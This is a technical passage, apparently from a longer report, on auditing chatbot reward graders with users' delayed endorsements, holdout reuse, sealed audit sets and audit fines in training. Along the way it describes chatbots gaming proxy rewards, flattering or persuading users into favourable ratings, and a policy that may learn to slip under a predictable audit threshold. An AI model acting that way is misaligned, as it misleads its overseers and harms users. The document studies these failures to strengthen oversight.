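The auditors must choose how many times they will check the results, and the threshold, before the first answers arrive. They could reasonably set a lenient threshold for pausing and a strict one for announcing that a checkpoint is harmful, since a needless pause delays training by a few weeks and a missed harm affects every later user.

### Exposing users to a suspect checkpoint

Collecting delayed endorsement of a checkpoint requires letting real people talk to it, even when the auditors already distrust it. *RLHS* cites the ethical difficulty of exposing people to real consequences as a reason for simulating those consequences instead.

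If the developer would otherwise release C, surveying 118 users first puts far fewer people at risk, since a popular chatbot may reach millions within days. But if transcripts already show C encouraging people to cut off their families, the developer can discard it and lose only computing time. Testing it on users to get a better measurement would then be hard to justify.

CAST shows how difficult the intermediate cases are. The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 but continued to test a third drug, moricizine, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they also changed the protocol to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. The evidence against the first two drugs didn't settle whether moricizine was harmful, and patients at higher risk might have had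 more to gain from it. In August 1991 the investigators also stopped the moricizine part of the trial early, because of excess deaths.

People who test a chatbot should at least know that they are talking to an experimental version whose effects are uncertain. OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, in which interested users opt in to try a model before launch, is one way to recruit such testers. These volunteers probably like chatbots more than most people do, so their answers may be too favourable. Excluding users in crisis protects them during the test, but the audit then can't detect harm to them before release.

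To increase exposure gradually, the auditors might start with 20 users, have a clinician read every transcript, and contact each user after two days before enrolling anyone else. After the audited conversation, they can move users to the reference checkpoint to limit further harm while they wait for day 14. If the reference checkpoint then talks the woman out of sending a rash message that C had drafted, her later answer will make C look better than it was, but protecting users justifies that bias.

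## How does the audit set leak into training, and what prevents it?

The *audit set* is the users, conversations and later answers that a developer reserves for checking the grader. When the developer uses those answers to decide whether to stop a training run or block a release, the answers influence which chatbot people get. This influence is intended, but each use makes the answers a less independent check.

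### How the answers get into training

The audit set leaks most directly when a developer uses its answers as reward. A developer with several thousand delayed endorsements has the data to train a wellbeing reward model and will be tempted to do so, but can then no longer use those answers to check it. A developer can measure without leaking. For example, in their main runs, Wang and colleagues scored 10% of the training replies with the gold models but kept those scores out of the reward.

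The answers can also reach training through the grader. Suppose the auditors find that C's users disliked its gushing, and someone adds a line about gushing to the rubric. The gap on those conversations then shrinks, partly because the new rubric suits those particular users. If a team tests 50 wordings on the same 118 answers, and each has a true correlation of 0.4 with endorsement, the best one could appear to have a correlation of about 0.57. That figure assumes the wordings' errors are independent, and the exaggeration is smaller when similar wordings share errors.

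Using the answers to choose checkpoints or training settings leaks less. EvalStop, the stopping rule described in the previous section, does this by design. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. Developers therefore have a good reason to evaluate often, although they reuse the evaluation data each time.

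The least direct leak comes from people or problems that appear in both sets. Suppose the woman whose brother wants money rated an earlier conversation, and that rating helped to train the grader. Her answer about a later conversation is a weaker test than a stranger's, because it reflects the same brother and the same tendency to rate generously or harshly. Splitting the data by conversation wouldn't prevent this. If the chatbot has a memory and the survey appears inside the chat, the policy may also read her answer the next time she writes.

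### What choosing the best checkpoint costs

Suppose a developer surveys 400 users about each of 20 equally good checkpoints. Each checkpoint's average rating has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05 SD. The highest of the 20 averages is typically about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring checkpoint seems about 0.09 SD better than it is. With three checkpoints, the overestimate would be 0.04 SD.

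Picking the checkpoint with the highest score does no harm here, since the checkpoints are equally good. But reporting that score without accounting for the selection overstates the checkpoint's endorsement. The error of 0.09 SD is nearly as large as C's endorsement gain of 0.10 SD in the worked example. A fresh survey of the chosen checkpoint removes the bias.

Measured leakage effects range from negligible to serious, depending largely on the amount of data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a comparison of safety classifiers, measured how much one model's scores rose from choosing its checkpoint on the test set instead of on separate validation data. The gain was at most 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and below 0.01 on five of the six tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined an optimizer that chooses the best of several instructions for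 a language model. With only 16 validation examples, validation overstated the chosen instruction's gain by 5.5 and 6.6 percentage points on two tasks. With larger validation sets, the overstatement was 0.7 and 2.4 points.

Choosing among a few candidates leaks little information about the answers. Naming one of 20 checkpoints takes about 4.3 bits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if earlier results can be described in k bits, they can multiply the probability of a misleading result by at most 2^k. With 400 respondents, the chance of overstating a single checkpoint's endorsement by more than 0.155 SD is about 0.1%. If that checkpoint was chosen from 20, the chance is at most 2%.

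Training on the answers has no such limit. If a developer fits a reward model with 100 adjustable weights to 400 answers that are pure noise, the fitted scores will correlate with those answers at about 0.5 but won't predict anyone else's. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, so it can fit noise even more closely, and the developer then trains the policy against whatever the reward model has learned.

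The reassuring argument applies only to a short list of candidates that existed before anyone saw the answers. If the team uses the results to design 20 new checkpoints, tests those on the same users' data, and repeats this for ten rounds, there are 20^10 possible histories, or about 10 trillion. Multiplying an error probability by that number gives no useful bound. Informal choices based on the results, such as dropping a topic from the analysis because its results looked odd, add to the number of possible histories too.

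Selection can also favour a checkpoint with a real fault. If one of the 20 persuades its users to think well of its advice, it may really have the highest delayed endorsement, and a fresh survey will also show this.

### A holdout set that survives reuse

A *holdout set* is data reserved for a final check. Dwork and colleagues show how quickly repeated use can make one unreliable. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. They then simulated an analyst who kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were unrelated to the attributes.

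Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. For the audit, the open data could be a *tuning set* of conversations whose answers the team may study freely, and the holdout set a second group of conversations whose answers stay secret. The team submits a question that has a numerical answer between 0 and 1 for each conversation, such as how far a new rubric's prediction was from the user's rating. The program then works as follows:

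1. It averages the answers in the tuning set and in the secret set.
2. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the tuning average, which the team already had.
4. If the difference is above it, it returns the secret average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
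5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the new rubric's average error is 0.15 on the tuning set and 0.16 on the secret set, the program returns 0.15, so the team learns only that the rubric works about as well on users outside the tuning set. If the secret average were 0.25, the team would get a noisy figure such as 0.24 and lose one unit of budget. The noise keeps the replies from depending much on any one user. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy close to 50%, and in a version with 20 informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

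The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But for 20 questions, a budget of one, and a 95% chance of keeping every error below 0.1, the formal guarantee requires more than a million respondents, which is far too many for a survey. If the team fixed its 20 questions in advance, about 335 respondents would be enough, and giving each question its own 335 fresh respondents would take 6,700. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, but even with looser settings, their experiment used 10,000 holdout examples. Fresh respondents are better protection for an audit with a few hundred answers.

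A simpler method from the same paper, *SparseValidate*, gives only yes-or-no answers and limits the number of failures. If it stops at the first failure, 20 questions can produce only 21 different records, compared with over a million if it continued through all 20 regardless of failures. This is a good reason to give a training team a pass-or-fail verdict instead of a table of results.

### The Ladder

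Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because contestants can submit many entries and see how each scores on hidden data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. In the paper's simulation, an ordinary leaderboard calculated scores from 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels. The combined entry scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

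A team can accidentally do much the same if it tries many small changes to a rubric, keeps each one that improves agreement with the stored answers, and combines the ones it kept.

The Ladder limits the damage by not reporting small improvements. If a new entry beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, the contestant sees the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise he sees the old best score. Random entries rarely improve the score by that much, so he learns little from them. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions makes the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard ten times larger, but raises the Ladder's worst-case bound by only about a quarter.

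Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that calculates the margin from the standard error of the difference between two entries. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as the contest's own system. They suggest the Ladder explains why reusing test sets sometimes causes little trouble. Researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are already following its rule.

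The Ladder is less suitable for finding harm because it reports only the best result so far. If that is B's endorsement gain of 0.25 SD, the developer who submits C will see 0.25 again and won't learn that C's gain is only 0.10. A one-sided version of Thresholdout fits the audit better, since it can be set to respond only when the open data make a grader look better than it is.

Both methods also need an accurate count of who is querying the audit set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. Several teams that query one audit set separately and share their results are like one contestant with several accounts.

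### When the policy changes the people who answer

A user's delayed endorsement applies only to her conversation with one checkpoint, unlike a photo's label in a classification contest, which is the same for every entry. Nobody can know how she would have answered after talking to another checkpoint. Developers can therefore use stored answers to test a new grader on old transcripts, but not to test a new policy. Thresholdout and the Ladder can protect against overfitting to the audit set when developers revise a rubric, but each new checkpoint needs new conversations and new respondents.

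The guarantees also assume that every respondent is drawn independently from one unchanging population. A released chatbot can change that population. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study cases where the data later used to judge a model changes partly because of the model and partly for other reasons. If people who dislike A's flattery leave and those who like it stay, the users available for testing C will like flattery more than the original users did. Randomly assigning the remaining users to C or the reference checkpoint keeps the comparison fair for them, but the results won't represent the people who left.

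Keeping users' answers secret also doesn't prevent C from influencing them. If C has changed its users' standards for judging a conversation, their answers will reflect the new standards.

### Putting gold checks into the reward on purpose

Some developers may decide that leakage is worthwhile, since a truer measure could improve the chatbot if it entered the reward. Wang and colleagues tested this with gold reward models in place of people. They trained a Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy and audited a share of its replies. An unaudited reply received the proxy's score, and an audited reply received:

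reward = gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

F sets the size of the fine, which is F times the excess rent. Suppose a reply has a proxy score of 1.5 and a gold score of 0.5, so its rent (proxy minus gold) is 1.0. With a tolerance of 0.6, the excess is 0.4. If F is 5, the fine is 2 and the reward is 0.5 − 2, or −1.5. If F is 50, the fine is 20 and the reward is −19.5.

The experiment varied how often audits happened but kept the audit probability times the fine, F, equal to 1, so rarer audits carried proportionally larger fines. The win rate below is the share of 300 prompts on which judges preferred the trained policy's reply to the original policy's.

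| Condition | Share of replies audited | F | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Gold score only | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Each tenfold rise in audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval: 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, because a few replies with very large fines can dominate an update. Frequent audits also supply more gold scores, which might have caused the gain instead. To check this, they audited 5% of replies but imposed no fine. The win rate rose by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 with a fine, so most of the benefit at that audit rate seems to come from the fine.

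Targeted audits, which checked a reply when the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than a Llama proxy did, reached a win rate of 73.1% but needed more audits. The rule was meant to select 5% of replies but selected 8.2%, because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Random and targeted audits raised the win rate by about the same amount per thousand audits (0.28 and 0.26 points).

A policy can also learn to avoid a predictable audit rule. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more replies than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. Still, random audits are the safer default because their cost is predictable and they have no threshold to exploit.

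Once gold scores had entered training, Wang and colleagues no longer treated them as a neutral evaluation and instead used two Gemma judges for the main result. In the table, rare, severe audits halved the capture index but barely changed the win rate, so someone who looked only at the gap between proxy and gold scores would have concluded that the audits had worked.

A developer can't easily copy this scheme with users' later answers. Each run produced 307,200 replies, so even the 2% condition required about 6,100 gold checks, as many answers as 52 survey groups of 118 people would give. Those answers would also arrive two weeks after the update they were meant to inform. A developer could train a reward model on delayed endorsements and use it for the checks, but would still need a separate group of users to evaluate the result.

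### Closing the gap by moving the error

Correcting a fault that an audit finds in the grader can have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward can push the policy towards another. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model that scores general quality, and subtracted a penalty for each word fragment in the reply. They did four runs with no penalty, four with a moderate penalty and four with a strong one.

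The strong penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, but accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left these measures at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A plausible reason is that hedging makes replies longer, and reward models tend to score confident replies higher.

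Wang and colleagues' own length penalty had a similar drawback. It cut replies to 152 tokens and lowered the win rate to 60.4%, below the result with no audit.

An audit of old conversations can't reveal this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can produce identical scores on a fixed set of test replies, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every reply. The proof fixes the test replies and the repaired reward, and varies only the policy trained against that reward. Different starting policies make different replies likely, so training can lead them to different faults.

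In the example of the brother, suppose a new rubric line penalizes gushing. The grader's scores on C's stored transcripts fall, and the gap closes. Training against the new rubric may then produce a policy that replies with complete certainty that the woman's brother will accept her refusal. C's transcripts contained no such replies, so the repaired grader's good result on them is no evidence of how it scores that certainty.

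Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the repaired reward to train a policy or select replies, then examining the output, with at least two starting policies. They advise tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Even their own checks cover only the features that someone thought to measure. A new group of wellbeing chatbot users could report harms that nobody had listed, if they noticed them.

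### A sealed audit set

A practical design separates the answers that the team may learn from and the answers that decide a release. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar division for science, with one set for exploring hypotheses and another for confirming them before publication. For a chatbot release, it could work like this:

1. Before the first conversation, the developer randomly assigns each user to training, tuning or the sealed set, and keeps members of one household together. The assignment is permanent.
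2. The training team studies the tuning users' answers freely. It may revise the rubric with them, compare checkpoints, or read the complaints.
3. The team freezes one candidate checkpoint, the grader, and the rule for passing.
4. A custodian outside the training team surveys the sealed users, keeps their answers, and runs the frozen grader on their transcripts.
5. The custodian tells the team only whether the candidate passed, and records the query in a log.
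6. After the release decision, the custodian hands over the full results, including the gap. Those answers join the tuning set, and the next candidate gets new sealed users.

The custodian could be an internal audit department or an outside institute, as long as its staff's pay and promotion don't depend on the release date. It also needs permission to unseal answers if a respondent describes an emergency, because helping that person matters more than keeping the test clean. The custodian can then retire the affected answers early.

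The log should cover changes of plan as well as queries. Wang and colleagues list each later change to their analysis next to the data they had seen when they made it, so readers can judge whether the results could have influenced the decision. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, shows why this is necessary even when the selection rule is fixed in advance. No checkpoint met the rule, so the developers waived one item. In that item, the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, and the developers reported this as a remaining fault of the released model. They froze their finalist before it answered any of the sealed prompts.

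A sensible rule is to pass a candidate checkpoint only if the sealed survey rules out a fall in endorsement of 0.15 SD or more from the reference checkpoint. By the sample-size formula used earlier, this takes 698 completed answers for each checkpoint. A candidate as good as the reference then passes four times in five, and one that is 0.15 SD worse passes one time in 40.

The developer also needs to limit the number of attempts in the log, because even with new respondents, a team can keep trying until a candidate passes by luck. A candidate that is 0.15 SD worse has a 5% chance of passing at least one of two tests, and a 22% chance with ten. The developer could allow two attempts per release and require a substantial change to the policy before any more.

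These precautions use up many answers from users, which are scarce. One sealed test takes 1,396 answers, or about 3,500 invitations if 40% of users reply, so four releases a year would take 5,584 answers. The tuning set needs perhaps 472 more to compare the reference and three checkpoints. The team can learn from the sealed answers too, but only after the test is retired.

A small developer may have only 472 answers. Splitting them equally between tuning and sealed sets, with four checkpoints in each, would leave 59 answers per checkpoint and widen the 95% interval for a change in endorsement from ±0.26 to ±0.36 SD. The developer would do better to choose a candidate by other means, such as expert reading and early ratings, and save every delayed answer for one sealed comparison with the reference. With 236 respondents per checkpoint, the interval narrows to ±0.18 SD. That is still too wide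 to rule out a fall of 0.15 SD if the two checkpoints are equally good, so the developer would have to accept a looser rule or recruit more people.
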